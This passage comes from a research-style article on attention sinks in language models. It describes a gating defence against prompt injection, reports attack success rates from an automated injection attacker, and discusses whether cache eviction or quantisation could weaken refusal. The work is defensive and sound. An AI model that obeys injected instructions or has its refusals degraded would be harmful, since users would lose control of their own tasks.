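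Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, a study published in October 2026, use attention gates to defend against it. Software labels each token as trusted (the system prompt, the user's request and the model's own text), untrusted (usually the output of tools) or part of the chat template. Each head then has a learned number $g$ for every pair of labels, and the attention weights become

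$$\tilde A_{ij} = \frac{\sigma(g_{c_i c_j})\,e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k \sigma(g_{c_i c_k})\,e^{s_{ik}}},$$

where $c_i$ is the label of token $i$. These gates act on attention weights, whereas Qiu and colleagues' gates act on a head's output.

Suppose a head gives 20% of its attention to the BOS token, 40% to the user's request and 40% to an injected instruction. If the gates are 0.9 for the template, 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the shares become 29%, 65% and 6%. Most of the attention that the injected instruction loses goes to the request, and the rest goes to the sink.

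In gpt-oss, the learned bias $b$ takes attention away from the tokens, so Shilov and colleagues gave it gates too. They kept $b$ frozen and added $\log \sigma(g)$ to it, with a separate $g$ for each head and each label of the attending token. If all the gates are equal, they cancel out and the model behaves as before. Otherwise, training can make a head more or less idle depending on the attending token's label.

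The method trains only 18,432 parameters in gpt-oss-20b. The training data pairs each user instruction with an injected one, and the model learns to prefer the answer that follows the user's instruction. The table gives the highest success rate of attacks by RL-Hammer, which trains a language model to write injections against a chosen target. SecAlign is an existing defence that fine-tunes the model on the same kind of data.

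| Model | No defence | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

An attacker with full access to the weights of gpt-oss-20b needed about three times as much computation to succeed half the time against the gated model as against the undefended one. The gates hardly changed the model's general ability. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test, gpt-oss-20b scored 67.2% with the gates and 68.3% without them when the prompt contained five worked examples, compared with 59.4% for SecAlign. However, on AgentDyn, a tool-use test, the defence reduced the share of tasks that Llama completed when not under attack from 33.7% to 18.3%.

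The gates have to differ between heads. On AgentDojo, another tool-use benchmark, Shilov and colleagues reduced attention to untrusted text equally in all heads of gpt-oss-20b. At one setting, the model completed 60.8% of tasks under attack, and 11.1% of attacks succeeded. With learned gates, it completed 59.6% of tasks, and 1.1% of attacks succeeded. The learned gates reduced attention to untrusted text in most heads but increased it in some. When only the gates that increased attention were active, the model correctly flagged 28.2% of injections in emails, compared with 11.0% without gates and 3.1% with all gates active.

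These results concern prompt injection, which is a different problem from refusal. A model resists an injection by ignoring the attacker's instruction and continuing the user's task. It can do this without recognising that the instruction is harmful, as the low detection rate suggests. When a user asks for a phishing email, the request and any adversarial text the user adds are all trusted, so the gates on untrusted text don't act on them.

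The other gates could still affect refusal, because BOS is a template token and gpt-oss has gates on its learned bias. Shilov and colleagues' tests with fully trusted prompts measure knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, so the effect on responses to harmful requests is unknown. A fairly direct test of whether idle attention influences refusal would be to change only the gates on the bias in gpt-oss while the model processes harmful and harmless requests.

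### Cache eviction and quantisation

Ordinary use can also disturb a sink. Software that evicts old entries from the cache may drop the first token. Quantisation, which stores numbers at lower precision to save memory, can lose accuracy when there are massive activations. Suppose a layer's activations share one scale with 127 steps on each side of zero. If the largest activation is 1,053, each step is about 8.3, and an ordinary value of 3 rounds to zero. If the largest is 94, as in Qiu and colleagues' gated model, each step is about 0.74, and 3 becomes 2.96.

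Zuhri and colleagues found that their smaller Softpick model kept more of its ability than the softmax model when they quantised both. MIT HAN Lab speculates that the learned bias helps gpt-oss work with weights of about four bits. OpenAI post-trained the gpt-oss models with over 90% of their weights already in that format, so their safety scores don't measure the effect of quantising a model after it has learned to refuse.

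The streaming experiments by Xiao and colleagues and the quantisation tests by Zuhri and colleagues did not measure refusal, so their results do not show whether disturbing the sink weakens refusal specifically. A test of this would also need to measure general ability, because a model that has lost its sink soon produces nonsense. Suppose evicting the first token lowers refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 40%. If correct answers to easy questions also fall from 90% to 38%, the likely cause is general damage. If they fall only to 88%, the effect is more specific to refusal.

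When researchers evict the first token from the cache, they must keep the request there, or the model may comply only because it no longer has access to the harmful words. As a further control, they could evict an ordinary token instead. They could also damage the model in a way that leaves the sink alone, for instance by adding noise to the weights until perplexity rises as much as it does when the first token is evicted. For quantisation, they could keep the first token's keys and values at full precision and quantise everything else. If this restored refusals but hardly changed accuracy on other tasks, the disturbed sink would be the likely cause of the lost refusals.
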